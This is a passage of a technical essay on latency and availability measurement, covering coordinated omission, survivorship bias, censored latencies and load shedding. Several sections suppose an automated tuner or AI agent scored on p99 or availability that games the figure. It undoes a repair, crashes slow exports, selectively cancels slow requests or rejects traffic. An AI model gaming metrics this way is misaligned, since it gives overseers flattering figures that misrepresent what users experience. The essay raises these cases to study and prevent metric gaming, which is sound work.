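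Suppose a user's requests succeed at 12:00, fail at 12:05, and succeed at 12:20 and 12:25. The user has 10 minutes of uptime and 15 of downtime, so user-uptime is 40%. The success ratio is 75%. If the user's software also retries at 12:06 and 12:07 and fails both times, the success ratio falls to 50%, but user-uptime stays at 40% because the downtime is still 15 minutes.

A script that sends a thousand requests a minute adds only one minute of uptime or downtime per minute. Strictly, the formula weighs users by how long they are active, so someone who works in Gmail all day counts for more than someone who checks it once. The paper nevertheless describes this as weighing each user equally.

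The paper tests user-uptime on simulated users who lose service for 15 minutes of an hour, so true availability is 75%. Without retries, user-uptime and the success ratio both average about 75%, though user-uptime varies less between runs. With retries, only the success ratio falls below the true value. The biases also appear in Google's production data. In one large group of users, 1% made 62% of all requests, so the success ratio mostly reflected that 1%. In another case, a mail-syncing program could not handle large mailboxes and retried without pausing. This lowered the success ratio for a customer with over 100,000 users, although only a handful had the problem.

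The success ratio remains useful alongside user-uptime. Google Drive engineers were investigating what looked like one long fault when they plotted both measures together and saw them diverge on day 18. An attempted repair had introduced a second fault, and client programs reacted to it differently.

Monthly averages can still hide a short outage, so Google also computes user-uptime for the worst minute, the worst hour and so on up to the whole period. One service had 99.991% availability for a quarter, but these figures showed that it fell to 92% for about two hours.

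User-uptime still depends on what the logs contain. A refused request cannot start a period of downtime if the log omits it or labels its 429 response as something other than a failure. Google's published results come from its servers and ignore faults in users' devices and mobile networks. Pinterest's first version of the measure, which Mukherji (2021) presented at an engineering conference, also covered only the server. Someone must also choose which operations to include. Google took about a year to introduce the measure across its office products, and spent most of that time making this choice and deciding whether users could notice each operation's failures.

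The cutoff can also keep a failure from lowering user-uptime. Suppose the user whose request failed at 12:05 gives up and returns at 13:00. The 55-minute absence exceeds the cutoff, so it counts as inactivity. The record up to 13:00 has five minutes of uptime and no downtime, so user-uptime is 100%, while the success ratio for the same two requests is 50%. Hauer and colleagues tried multiples of the 30-minute cutoff and found that Gmail's overall figure barely changed. The effect could be much larger for a service whose failures regularly drove people away for longer than the cutoff.

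## Coordinated omission: tests that send fewer requests when the system stalls

A client that holds back requests during an outage makes availability look better than it is. Load tests, which send artificial requests to a service to measure how quickly it answers under a given amount of traffic, often make latency look better by accident in the same way. If the test waits for each answer before sending the next request, it sends almost nothing while the service is stalled, so it records very few slow requests.

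Gil Tene, a co-founder of the Java software company Azul Systems, named this error coordinated omission because the requests the test omits coincide with the system's slow periods. High Scalability's *Your Load Generator is Probably Lying to You*, a summary of one of Tene's talks, calls it an accidental conspiracy because the way the tools work produces it without anyone intending it.

### Open and closed loops

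In a closed loop, a fixed number of simulated users each send a request, wait for the answer, perhaps pause to "think", and then send another. In an open loop, new requests arrive whether or not earlier ones have finished. The load in a closed loop therefore depends on the system under test:

requests per second = users / (response time + think time)

If ten users each send a new request as soon as the previous one is answered, and each answer takes 100 ms, they send 100 requests per second in total. If answers slow to 3 seconds, they send 3.3 per second, so the system receives 97% less traffic when it is slow.

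Brooker simulated this effect in *Open and Closed, Omission and Collapse*. The server takes 0.1 ms on average for most requests but 10 ms for one in a thousand, and it is busy 80% of the time. With a single closed-loop client, the p99 is below 1 ms, because the client waits for each response before sending another request and so never forms a queue. With open-loop arrivals, the p99 is above 25 ms, because requests queue behind each slow one and some wait behind a second slow one before the queue clears.

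Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, admits he would probably write a closed loop if he weren't thinking about it. A closed loop also uses fewer resources. *On Coordinated Omission*, from the database company ScyllaDB, explains that a simple open-loop tool starts a new thread for every request. In its trial, creating 100,000 threads took 0.9 seconds, so a tool that has to send 100,000 requests every second would have almost no time left for the requests themselves. Tools therefore reuse a fixed set of workers that each send one request at a time, which makes the loop closed even though the tool's developer meant to simulate an open one. A worker that gets its answers in 10 ms can send at most 100 requests per second, and fewer if the database slows down.

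### Tene's frozen system

In Tene's example, a test sends 100 requests per second for 100 seconds, and the system answers each in 1 ms. The system then freezes for another 100 seconds. If users had kept sending at the same rate, they would have sent 10,000 more requests during the freeze, one every 10 ms. The first would have waited 100 seconds and the last 10 ms, provided the system answered all of them as soon as the freeze ended. Their mean wait would have been 50 seconds, which makes the mean over all 20,000 requests 25 seconds. The 75th percentile would have been 50 seconds, because the 15,000th-shortest wait falls halfway through the requests sent during the freeze.

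A closed-loop test with one client sends a single request during the freeze and waits 100 seconds for the answer. It records 10,001 response times, of which 10,000 are 1 ms. The mean is 11 ms. Even the 99.99th percentile, which is the 10,000th entry, is 1 ms.

Some tools notice after the freeze that they are behind and send the 9,999 missing requests in a burst. The system has recovered by then and answers each in 1 ms, so the record now has one slow entry in 20,000, about half the share it had before. (High Scalability gives a 75th percentile of 50 seconds for this case, but a record with a single slow entry cannot produce that.)

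Now suppose an engineer fixes the freeze, and the system answers every request in 5 ms during the second 100 seconds. Each answer arrives before the next request is due, so the test omits no requests.

| System and test | Recorded requests | Mean | p75 | p99 | p99.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezes, all due requests counted | 20,000 | 25 s | 50 s | 98 s | 99.98 s |
| Freezes, closed-loop test | 10,001 | 11 ms | 1 ms | 1 ms | 1 ms |
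| Freezes, test catches up afterwards | 20,000 | 6 ms | 1 ms | 1 ms | 1 ms |
| Answers in 5 ms, closed-loop test | 20,000 | 3 ms | 5 ms | 5 ms | 5 ms |

The closed-loop p99 makes the repaired system look five times slower than the one that froze. High Scalability expects that a team relying on these figures would undo the repair. A tuner scored on this p99 would also undo it, by trying both settings and keeping the one with the lower p99, even if it could not access the record or reject requests.

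The same bias favours one long pause over many short ones. If the system paused 200 times for half a second each instead of once for 100 seconds, the closed-loop test would record about 200 slow requests among 10,200, and the p99 would rise from 1 ms to 500 ms. A tuner that controls how often a program pauses to free memory could therefore learn to postpone this work until it takes very long.

Both the mean and the maximum would have ranked the two systems in Tene's example correctly. The maximum is 100 seconds for one and 5 ms for the other, and Tene advises always reporting it. If the test doesn't catch up, the number of requests also reveals the problem, because the test will have sent only 10,001 of the 20,000 it should have sent.

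### Two ways to correct the record

The first correction measures latency from the moment each request was due. The tool fixes a schedule before the test starts, in which request number k is due at

start + (k − 1) × interval

When a slow response puts a worker behind schedule, the worker sends the overdue requests as soon as it can, without skipping any or rescheduling later ones. The tool records each request's latency from the time it was due until its response arrived.

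ScyllaDB gives the example of a worker that should send a request every 250 ms and whose first request takes 1 second. Suppose each later request takes 10 ms. The second was due at 250 ms but goes out at 1,000 ms and finishes at 1,010 ms, so its corrected latency, measured from when it was due, is 760 ms. The next three have corrected latencies of 520, 280 and 40 ms, after which the worker is back on schedule. Without the correction, all four would be recorded as 10 ms.

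The second correction adds the missing requests to the record afterwards. HdrHistogram, a library for recording latencies, can do this if the tester specifies the expected interval between requests. When a latency exceeds that interval, the library stores it along with additional entries, each one interval shorter than the last, stopping before an entry would be shorter than the interval. For example, a latency of 1,000 ms with an interval of 250 ms produces entries of 1,000, 750, 500 and 250 ms. In Tene's example, the single 100-second entry produces 9,999 more, from 99.99 seconds down to 10 ms, and the record then matches the full count in the first row of the table.

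Back-filling assumes that requests would have kept arriving at a steady interval and that the stall would have delayed all of them until the same moment. This is true when the whole system freezes, but not when a single request is slow and the others are unaffected. Suppose a test sends a request every 10 ms, and one of them is a 3-second export that delays nothing else. Back-filling adds 299 entries for requests that were never slow, and 249 of those entries exceed a 500 ms objective.

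Back-filling also works badly if the tool sends the missed requests late and records them as fast. In Tene's example, the record would contain both the 9,999 invented entries and 9,999 late requests at 1 ms, so the 75th percentile would be 25 seconds instead of 50. ScyllaDB recommends timing each request from when it was due if the tool sends missed requests late, and back-filling if the tool skips them.

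### How much the correction changes

ScyllaDB tested its own database with the Yahoo! Cloud Serving Benchmark (YCSB), a widely used load-testing tool for databases. The p99 read latency was 249 microseconds when one worker sent requests as fast as it could, reaching 8,744 operations per second. It rose to about 665 milliseconds, roughly 2,700 times as long, when the test targeted 8,000 operations per second and measured latency from the time each request was due to be sent.

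Those two runs differ in load as well as in how the tool measured latency. The second run gives a cleaner comparison because YCSB reported both uncorrected latency (647 µs) and corrected latency (665 ms) for the same requests. ScyllaDB sells the database tested, but the higher figure does not make the database look good. A bigger reservation is that the run achieved only 6,442 of its target 8,000 operations per second. A worker that cannot keep up falls further behind the longer the test lasts, so 665 ms is a poor guide to the latency users would see at a load the database could sustain.

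*The Cost of Garbage Collection for State Machine Replication* (Liang, Charapko and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect at a load that both of its systems were supposed to handle. It compared C++ and Java versions of the same data store. Java programs pause from time to time for garbage collection, to reclaim memory they no longer need, and the researchers limited the servers' memory to force such pauses. They ran YCSB against both versions with 64 clients and a target of 20,000 operations per second. By default, YCSB reported a p99 latency of 5 ms for C++ and 8 ms for Java. When latency was measured from the time each request was due, C++ stayed at 5 ms and Java rose to 966 ms. Someone choosing a language from the default figures would have missed a nearly 200-fold difference. YCSB has offered the corrected measurement since 2015, but users have to switch it on.

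Friedrich, Wingerath and Ritter (2017) compared the correction with a true open loop in *Coordinated Omission in NoSQL Database Benchmarking* and showed that it has errors of its own. Their tool, NoSQLMark, sends each request on time even if earlier ones are still waiting. They tested it and YCSB on a simulated database that could handle 1,250 operations per second, received 1,000 per second, and stalled for one second in a 90-second run. By simple arithmetic, 1,000 requests pile up during the stall and take another four seconds to clear, so the stall delays about 5,000 of the 90,000 requests. With four workers, YCSB can have only four requests in progress when the stall begins, so its uncorrected record leaves out nearly all of the delay.

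YCSB's corrected latencies were instead too high, particularly the mean and the 90th percentile. They came closer to NoSQLMark's as the number of workers rose to 128, but diverged again from 256 workers upward. Friedrich and his co-authors attribute the excess to overdue requests waiting at the client when they could already have been sent to the database. In Tene's example, if one worker sends the overdue requests one after another at 1 ms each, it needs 10 seconds to get through them, and the corrected 75th percentile is 55 seconds instead of 50. That figure would be right if the server handled one request at a time, but too high if it could have answered them all at once.

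On Cassandra, a real database, the difference went the other way in some runs. At 10,000 operations per second, about two-thirds of the maximum, the corrected percentiles fell below NoSQLMark's once YCSB had 96 workers or more. The true latencies are unknown, so the Cassandra tests show only that the two methods disagree, increasingly so as the load rises. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that no calculation afterwards can turn a closed-loop test into an open one. For someone tuning a system, though, the correction's errors matter much less than the error it removes, since the frozen system would never have a better corrected p99 than the one that answers in 5 ms.

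### When clients really do wait

Some clients wait for an answer before sending another request, and a closed-loop test of such clients omits nothing. Brooker argues that almost all stable production systems behave roughly like closed ones, because they limit either how many requests they handle at once or how fast requests may arrive. He offers no survey, but his simulation suggests that systems may need such limits to stay stable. When he let open-loop clients retry any request that took longer than 15 ms, the retries slowed the server, which caused more retries, and the queue grew without limit.

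Upadhyaya and Mishra (2026), in *LLMRunner*, argue for closed-loop tests of language-model services because people read a reply and think before they type the next message. They add that each turn lengthens the conversation the server must keep in memory, so a stream of unrelated single requests leaves out part of the real load.

The objection is right about individual users, but a service has many of them, and a test often uses a few workers to stand in for them all. The ten users above, who never pause, send about 100 requests per second, as would 6,000 users who each think for a minute on average between requests. If the service freezes for one second, the first group has only ten requests waiting, while about 100 people in the second group send a request during that second. The larger group is closed too, yet a test that simulated all 6,000 users with their pauses would record the stall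 almost as fully as an open loop. In a 100-second freeze, about 4,900 of them would end up waiting (if their pauses vary at random), compared with 10,000 requests in an open loop. This difference is not a measurement error, because the waiting users would not have sent anything more.

Brooker's brakes have a different weakness as a defence of closed-loop figures, because a limit on simultaneous requests doesn't stop people from making more. The excess requests wait to be admitted or are refused, and a test that never sends them reports only the latency of admitted requests.

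So a closed-loop test is valid if its simulated users resemble the real clients in number, pauses and reaction to delays. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide to research methods, advises being suspicious of any closed-loop benchmark that doesn't correct for coordinated omission. That seems too strict for the chatbot test with thousands of simulated people, but sensible for the usual test with a few dozen workers that never pause.

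### Language-model serving in 2026

Closed-loop tests are still common for the software that runs large language models. *AgentPerfBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents' requests, limits how many requests run at once. It measures time to first token, the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the reply, so it leaves out the time a request waits for a free slot. If the limit is 50 and the server freezes for a minute, at most 50 measurements can include the freeze. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) also has each of its 5 to 1,000 simulated users wait for an answer before sending another request.

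These designs work well for measuring how much work a server can do. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) justifies the closed loop by saying that it shows where a system saturates, and AgentPerfBench looks for the point at which adding simultaneous requests no longer raises the number completed per second. It is a mistake to read the p99 from such a test as the latency users would get if requests arrived at a fixed rate. SemiAnalysis' *Closed-loop benchmark*, a glossary entry for a public benchmark of language-model hardware, points out that faster systems receive more requests in the same test period. Two systems in one ranking may therefore have been tested under different loads.

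In *Think Before You Grid-Search*, Liu (2026) makes open-loop load the first rule for benchmarks that guide the tuning of language-model servers, and complains that evaluations rarely consider the distinction between open-loop and closed-loop load. Liu argues this but does not measure it. The method comes with instructions for AI agents that tune these servers. Without it, the agents would try one configuration after another and compare benchmark results, much as the tuner in Tene's example does.

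Papers disagree about how common closed loops are. Upadhyaya and Mishra describe open loops as the predominant method among existing tools. Two Google engineers, Chandrasekar and Kramberger, report in *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks* (2026) that many tools have replaced target rates with a cap on simultaneous requests, and they argue that this hides latency spikes. Neither paper gives a count. A tool can also have both a target rate and a cap, which blurs the boundary between open and closed loops. For example, LLMRunner's open-loop mode includes a configurable cap, and once a test reaches it, each new request has to wait for an old one to finish.

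A tool can miss its target rate even without a cap. Chandrasekar and Kramberger ran several tools against a simulated server that replies without computing anything. Asked for 1,000 requests per second, two popular tools managed 146 and 443, because each ran as a single Python process that could not keep up. Such tools may give no explicit warning. Here the measured latency was too high rather than too low, because the overloaded tools recorded replies late. Single-process tools added between 8 ms and 58 seconds. The engineers' own tool, which divides the work among many processes, reached the full rate and added 0.63 ms. They have an interest in that comparison, but they also propose a check that works for any tool. The tool logs the delay between when each request was due and when it was sent, and the test is valid only if the median, 90th and 99th percentiles of that delay are all below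 1 ms.

The choice of loop may also affect which product comes out ahead. *PrefixBench-H100* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) compared two programs for running language models, vLLM and TensorRT-LLM. With up to 32 requests in progress at once, TensorRT-LLM's median time to first token was 2.4 times shorter. At a fixed 16 requests per second, vLLM's 95th-percentile time to first token was 9.2 times shorter. But the two tests used different prompts, and vLLM already had the shorter 95th percentile in the first test (1.30 seconds against 1.58), so the reversal could come from the percentile or the prompts as easily as from the loop.

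Open-loop figures are also hard to interpret once the load exceeds a server's capacity. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (Anwar and Keshvadi, 2026) found that two programs whose throughput differed by 4.6% near saturation differed 12.3-fold in median time to first token. The slower program could not quite keep up with the arriving load, so its queue kept growing. In the simplest model of such a queue, if a server falls 4.4% short of the load, the median request waits about 14 seconds in a ten-minute test and about 28 seconds in a twenty-minute test. Anwar and Keshvadi recommend reporting latency together with the throughput the server sustained, which would also reveal when a closed-loop test had reduced its own load.

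## Requests that production metrics never record

A load tester can repair a record affected by coordinated omission because the test plan lists every request that was due. A live service has no such list, and when monitoring misses a user's request, the remaining data usually show no gap. Survivorship bias is the error of describing all requests by those that lasted long enough to be recorded. In live monitoring, it comes from ordinary design choices about where the clock starts, when a program records a latency and who reports it. A related error occurs when a request is recorded with part of its wait missing.

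### Clocks that start after the queue

Most dashboards at Twitter showed latency as measured on the server that ran the service. A request could wait in the network software or operating system of the client or server before the server started timing it. *Some latency measurement pitfalls*, Dan Luu's talk there, compares measurements from the client and server. For one service, p99 latency was about 16 ms at the server and about 240 ms at the client. Fewer than one request in a thousand took 240 ms or longer as measured at the server, compared with about one in a hundred at the client.

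Luu chose the examples to show a range of differences, so a 15-fold gap isn't typical. Engineers also couldn't correct for the gap with a fixed multiplier, because it varies between requests. At another service, most server readings were close to the client's, but some requests that the server timed at 10 ms took up to 500 ms at the client.

The largest gap appeared during an incident, when one cache server reported a p99 latency of 0.37 ms while its clients measured about 580 ms. Luu attributes the difference to the server, because the same clients saw no such delay from other servers. Clients that encountered too many failures then avoided the server for 30 seconds, so it received very few requests just after it had been slowest. Twitter's standard metrics, recorded once per minute, gave no useful indication of the delay or the drop in requests.

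Measuring latency at the client also has a drawback, because the measurement includes time spent queueing inside the client. A service's owners may therefore get an alert even when their service is running well.

*Metrics That Matter* (Treynor Sloss, Nukala and Rau, 2018) describes a similar surprise at Google. Gmail's web page at first had no code for timing responses, so engineers relied on server latency, which looked acceptable. When a new version measured the wait in the browser, the engineers initially refused to believe the data. They then reworked the server and the client, and Gmail's growth visibly picked up. The article gives no latencies, and other causes may have contributed to the growth.

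The hosting company Heroku gave its customers a misleading queue time for about two years. Its routers passed each request to one of the customer's "dynos", small virtual servers that often handled only one request at a time. In early 2013 Rap Genius, a song-lyrics site, ran load tests on a static page and measured an average of 6,330 ms, while Heroku's tools reported 40 ms. Rap Genius' *Heroku’s Ugly Secret* quotes a Heroku engineer's explanation that requests were waiting in a queue at the dyno. Heroku's logs recorded the time spent in the router's queue but not in the dyno's. The Register (2013) reported that Rap Genius had assumed Heroku's "intelligent routing" prevented any queueing. Ordinary visitors may have waited less than 6,330 ms, because a load test adds traffic of its own.

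Rap Genius accused Heroku of quietly switching to random routing in 2010. Heroku's *Updated Network Routing for Improved Performance* denies that the company changed the routing code on its older platform. Each router on that platform knew only which dynos it had itself made busy, so as Heroku added routers, requests ended up at dynos almost at random. Heroku agreed with Rap Genius that the reported queue time was wrong. In *Routing and Web Performance on Heroku*, Heroku co-founder Wiggins writes that the error lasted from 2011 to 2013 and that even the company's support team struggled to diagnose the delays.

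Heroku's *Better Queuing Metrics With Updated New Relic Add-On* describes a fix that changed the end point of the queue time measurement. Queue time now runs from when the router receives a request until the dyno starts working on it. The two timestamps come from different machines, whose clocks can drift apart, so the new figure has small errors.

Rap Genius also simulated its own site, with 9,000 requests per minute, 75 dynos and an average of 306 ms of work per request. When the router sent requests only to free dynos, none had to queue. With random routing, 62% queued, for 2.76 seconds on average, which adds about 1.7 seconds to the mean over all requests. The old metric covered only the wait at the router, so it would have shown almost no queueing in either case and would not have steered a tuner away from random routing.

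### Latencies written only on completion

Most programs record a request's latency when the request finishes. Tracing tools, which follow a request through several programs, divide it into "spans", each a timed record of one step. They normally send a span when the step ends, so if the program terminates first, the span is lost. Jaeger's *Add the ability to store/retrieve incomplete/partial spans* (2018), a feature request for a popular tracing tool, proposes saving long spans before they end for this reason.

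Newberg (2024), a co-founder of the app-monitoring company Embrace, describes users of some customers' apps who started a large upload and then switched to another app. The phone's operating system killed the first app before the upload finished. Monitoring that reports only finished spans would not show those uploads.

Queue times can have the same gap. A proposed fix in a bug report for Apache Hadoop, software for processing large data sets, would make the average queue time include calls whose clients timed out while the calls were still queued. Without the fix, the average omits these calls, which had waited longer than their clients allowed.

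When a server crashes, the latencies of all requests in progress are lost, and a slow request is more likely than a fast one to be in progress at that moment. The running example receives 98 fast requests per second, which take 100 ms each, and 2 slow ones, which take 3 seconds each. On average, 9.8 fast requests and 6 slow ones are in progress. Slow requests therefore make up 2% of the traffic but about 38% of the latencies lost when a crash happens at a random moment.

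The lost records are even more skewed toward slow requests if those requests cause the crash. Suppose a tuner lowers a memory limit until every order-history export crashes the process handling it. The exports never finish, so their latencies are never recorded, and p99 falls to 100 ms if the processes restart quickly. A tuner scored only on p99 would keep the new limit.

### Users who leave before the page reports

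Timing requests on the user's device includes waits that the server doesn't record, but the device has to send the measurement back. In *Beaconing In Practice* (2020), Jansma tested how often this works, using millions of page loads on one website over a week. When the page sent its timing data after it finished loading, the data arrived for 86.4% of visits. Also sending data when users left early raised this to 92.6%. Both percentages are of visits that sent a message as the page began to load, so they exclude anyone who left before that. Jansma warns that the missing visits aren't a representative sample and could hide real problems.

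The browser can count people who leave even earlier. Peña Moreno (2020), of Google's Chrome team, calls a visit abandoned if the user leaves before the browser has drawn any of the page's content. Users abandoned 8.6% of visits on Android and 2.5% on Windows. Among visits that had gone 10 seconds without content, they abandoned 33.1% on Android and 14.0% on Windows.

Because people abandon slow pages more often, a harmful change can look harmless. In an example from Peña Moreno, a change makes a page 1 second faster for half its users and 2 seconds slower for the other half, which makes the true average half a second slower. If half of the slowed users leave before the page sends its measurement, the recorded average stays the same, although the site has lost a quarter of its users.

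In *Survivorship Bias in Web Performance*, Hearne uses Chrome's abandonment rates to estimate how many visits a site fails to record. Hearne calculates that if every Android user waited exactly 4 seconds for content, a site that recorded a million visits would have missed another 210,000. The data don't support that precision, because the 17.3% abandonment rate used covers all loads that took longer than 4 seconds, some much longer, and excludes people who left sooner. Hearne also describes an unnamed retailer that stopped testing its site on the first iPad because it saw no traffic from that device. The site had recorded no visits from the iPad because it failed to load there.

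### A lighter page with a slower average

Survivorship bias can also make a real improvement look like a failure. Zacharias's *Page Weight Matters* describes a case from around 2010, when he was a web developer at YouTube. He cut the video page from as much as 1.2 MB to 98 KB and offered the light version to a fraction of users, who could opt in. After a week, the light version's average load time was higher than the ordinary page's.

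A colleague found the explanation by plotting the visits by location. The light page drew a disproportionate share of its traffic from Southeast Asia, South America, Africa and remote parts of Siberia, where it took more than two minutes to load. Zacharias infers that the ordinary page, more than ten times as heavy, would have taken over 20 minutes. People there had been unable to use YouTube, and word spread during the week that this version worked for them.

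Zacharias gives no figure for either average, and users chose the light page themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But his explanation fits the regional data, and a small number of new users can produce the effect. Suppose 1,000 visits each take 5 seconds. A lighter page cuts each of these to 2 seconds and attracts 50 new visits that take 120 seconds each. The mean rises from 5 to 7.6 seconds and the p99 from 5 to 120 seconds, even though the existing users wait less and the new ones can now watch a video.

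A tuner scored on either figure would bring back the heavy page. When a blog quoted *Page Weight Matters* in January 2013, a reader joked that refusing to serve the page to Siberia would be easier and would bring the benchmark "right into spec". Engineers can avoid both mistakes by comparing load times within each region and counting the visits from each. In the invented example, load times in the old regions would fall from 5 to 2 seconds, and visits from the new regions would rise from 0 to 50.

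### Estimating latency when some requests are cut off

A timed-out request is a censored observation, which gives only a minimum latency. Monitoring tools can obscure this. The monitoring company Netdata says that Envoy, a program that relays requests between services, includes each timed-out request in its latency distribution with the timeout as its latency. The timeout then looks like a natural limit on how slow the service gets.

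Medical researchers face the same problem when patients leave a study before it ends. They often use the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. Applied to latency, it goes through the answer times in order. At each one it calculates what fraction of the requests still running did not get an answer at that moment, and it multiplies these fractions together:

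S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ) over all answer times up to t

S(t) is the estimated share of requests that take longer than t. At each answer time, dᵢ is the number of requests answered and nᵢ is the number still running just before that time. A request that gets cut off counts towards nᵢ only until the cutoff.

Suppose a service receives ten requests and answers seven, after 100, 200, 300, 400, 500, 800 and 3,000 ms. The other three are cut off after 250, 350 and 450 ms because their servers restart for an update.

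| Time since the request began | Event | Still running just before | Fraction not answered | Estimated share that takes longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | Answer | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 200 ms | Answer | 9 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 250 ms | Cut off | 8 | – | 80% |
| 300 ms | Answer | 7 | 6/7 | 69% |
| 350 ms | Cut off | 6 | – | 69% |
| 400 ms | Answer | 5 | 4/5 | 55% |
| 450 ms | Cut off | 4 | – | 55% |
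| 500 ms | Answer | 3 | 2/3 | 37% |
| 800 ms | Answer | 2 | 1/2 | 18% |
| 3,000 ms | Answer | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The estimator in effect divides the weight of each cut-off request equally among the requests still running at that moment, all of which took longer. It gives a median of 500 ms, with 37% of requests above 500 ms. Dropping the three cut-off requests gives a median of 400 ms, with 29% (2 of 7) above 500 ms. Recording them as finished when they were cut off gives a median of 350 ms, with 20% above 500 ms.

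The estimator cannot reconstruct latencies beyond the longest time it has data for. If the running example has a 2-second timeout for every request, an estimated 2% of requests take longer than that. The p99 is therefore above 2 seconds, but the data do not show how far above.

### When slow requests are the ones cut off

The Kaplan–Meier estimator assumes that whether a request is cut off is unrelated to how much longer it would have taken. Restarts for updates probably come close to meeting this assumption. It fails when a program cancels requests because it predicts they will be slow.

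Suppose a controller cancels 102 of the running example's 200 slow requests after 50 ms. That leaves 9,898 requests, and 9,800 of them get an answer at 100 ms. The estimated share above 100 ms is 98 / 9,898, or 0.99%, so the estimated p99 is 100 ms, even though 2% of the original requests were slow. Deleting the 102 requests would give the same result. If the controller had cancelled 102 requests at random, the estimated share would have stayed at about 2%.

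The recorded latencies alone cannot show whether the assumption holds, because they would be almost the same for a service where only 1% of requests were slow and the controller cancelled 102 requests at random.

Late answers can sometimes supply the missing latencies, because a server may finish its work after the client has given up. Couchbase's *App Telemetry* (2025), a bug report about the database company's client software, points out that the client records a timed-out request at the moment of the timeout. It proposes waiting for the late answer and calculating the latency then. This doesn't help when cancelling the request stops the work or when no answer arrives.

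### Bounds that need no such assumption

Engineers can instead calculate the best and worst cases that fit the record. Suppose N requests arrived, k of them are known to have exceeded the latency limit, and c were cut off before they reached it. The share of slow requests then lies between

k / N and (k + c) / N

The lower bound assumes that all c requests would have met the limit, and the upper bound assumes that none would. For the ten requests above and a limit of 500 ms, k is 2 and c is 3, so the slow share is between 20% and 50%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of 37% lies inside this range. If a controller had cut off the three requests because they were going to take 3 seconds, the true share would be 50%.

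After the 102 selective cancellations in the running example, the bounds are 0.98% and 2%. The objective allows 1%, so the record doesn't establish that the service met it. If a controller is scored on the upper bound, cancelling a slow request doesn't in itself improve its score, because the request moves from k to c and the sum stays at 200. Cancelling a request that would have been fast makes the score worse. A cancellation can still improve the score if it frees enough capacity to bring other requests within the limit. The upper bound overstates the number of slow requests when cut-offs are unrelated to slowness, because it counts all of them as slow.

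Both bounds require counting all arriving requests before any can drop out, and counting those that were cut off. Envoy has separate counters for requests that timed out waiting for a response and for those cancelled before they got a connection.

The number of abandoned page visits missing from a site's metrics has to come from another source, such as the browser. Suppose 1% of a site's recorded Android page loads exceed its time limit, and users abandon another 8.6% of all visits before the site can record them. The recorded loads are 91.4% of all visits, so the slow share of all visits is between 0.9% and 9.5%, depending on how many of the abandoned visits were slow. Even the browser's count would leave out people who had stopped trying to open YouTube.

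The bounds also assume that the recorded latencies are correct. If the clock starts late, as it did on Twitter's cache server, each recorded latency is only a minimum. A request recorded at 0.37 ms may have exceeded a 500 ms limit, and the calculation would still count it as meeting the limit.

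## When rejecting requests helps users and when it only helps the metric

A full count of rejected requests shows how many users a service turned away, but not whether it should have done so. Since rejections can flatter latency and availability in so many ways, it is tempting to conclude that any program that rejects requests to improve its score is cheating. The argument would run as follows:

1. Latency and availability figures stand for a goal, which is that users get prompt answers.
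2. Rejecting requests can improve these figures.
3. Rejecting a request helps nobody, because the user who sent it gets no answer.
4. A program that rejects requests to raise its score therefore improves the figure without advancing the goal, which is reward hacking.

A rejected user goes without an answer, but other users may get one as a result, and this often happens when a service has more work than it can do. Large services routinely reject requests as protection against overload. *Overload Control for Scaling WeChat Microservices* (2018) describes a load-shedding system that covers all the microservices behind the Chinese messaging app WeChat.

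### A queue with too much work

Suppose a server can answer 100 requests per second and receives 120. Arrivals and workloads vary at random, as in the simple queue model used earlier, and the server handles requests one at a time in order of arrival. But it can hold only K requests, including the one in progress, and rejects any that arrive when it is full. In queueing theory, this is an M/M/1/K queue.

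Requests arrive 1.2 times as fast as the server can finish them, so over time it holds two requests 1.2 times as often as one, three 1.2 times as often as two, and so on up to K. If K is 1, the server is either empty or full, in the proportion 1 to 1.2. It is therefore full 1.2 / 2.2 = 54.5% of the time and rejects that share of requests. For any K,

rejected share = 0.2 × 1.2^K / (1.2^(K+1) − 1)

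The mean response time of accepted requests is the average number of requests in the server divided by the number it accepts per second. With K = 100, the server holds 95 requests on average and accepts 100 per second, so the mean response time is 950 ms. Goodput in the table uses the 500 ms limit from the running example.

| Room for K requests | Rejected | Mean response time of accepted requests | p99 of accepted requests | Time the server is idle | Goodput per second |
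|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.7% | 950 ms | 1.2 s | 0% | 0.03 |
| 10 | 19.3% | 69 ms | 167 ms | 3% | 96.9 |
| 1 | 54.5% | 10 ms | 46 ms | 45% | 54.5 |

The server can answer at most 100 of the 120 requests that arrive each second. If it has room for 100 requests at a time, it stays busy and rejects only the 20 per second it can't answer. But it gives a useful answer only about once every 38 seconds, because nearly every accepted request waits behind about 90 others. A server that never rejected requests would do even worse. Its queue would grow by 20 requests per second, so after ten minutes a new request would wait two minutes.

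Reducing K from 100 to 10 is a good trade. The server rejects about 3 more requests per second, but goodput rises from almost nothing to 97 per second. Even users who would happily wait two seconds might accept the change, since it cuts the mean response time by 880 ms. Availability measured at the server falls slightly, from 83.3% to 80.7%. Yanacek, the Amazon engineer, notes that this makes the benefits of load shedding hard to see on a chart of overall availability.

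Reducing K from 10 to 1 rejects another 42 requests per second. The p99 latency falls from 167 ms to 46 ms, but nearly all accepted requests already met the 500 ms limit, so the extra rejections reduce goodput. The server rejects more than half its traffic and is idle 45% of the time. This change mostly improves the measured latency, and a learning controller's reward determines whether it would make the change.

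Whether rejecting more requests helps users also depends on how soon they need an answer. If they needed one within 50 ms, goodput would be 54 per second with K = 1 and 31 with K = 10, so the smaller queue would serve them better. Engineers therefore need to set the latency limit based on users' needs before tuning the queue. Otherwise, they could justify almost any amount of rejection by choosing a stricter limit.

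### When clients retry

The queue model leaves out retries, which strengthen the case for rejection. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) studies metastable failures, which persist after their original cause has gone. In its main example, a server can handle 10 requests per second and normally receives 9.5. Clients give up after 9 seconds and retry up to three times. The load rises to 20 requests per second for 200 seconds, then returns to 9.5. In the simulation, the queue is still full 600 seconds later, and the server is doing almost no useful work.

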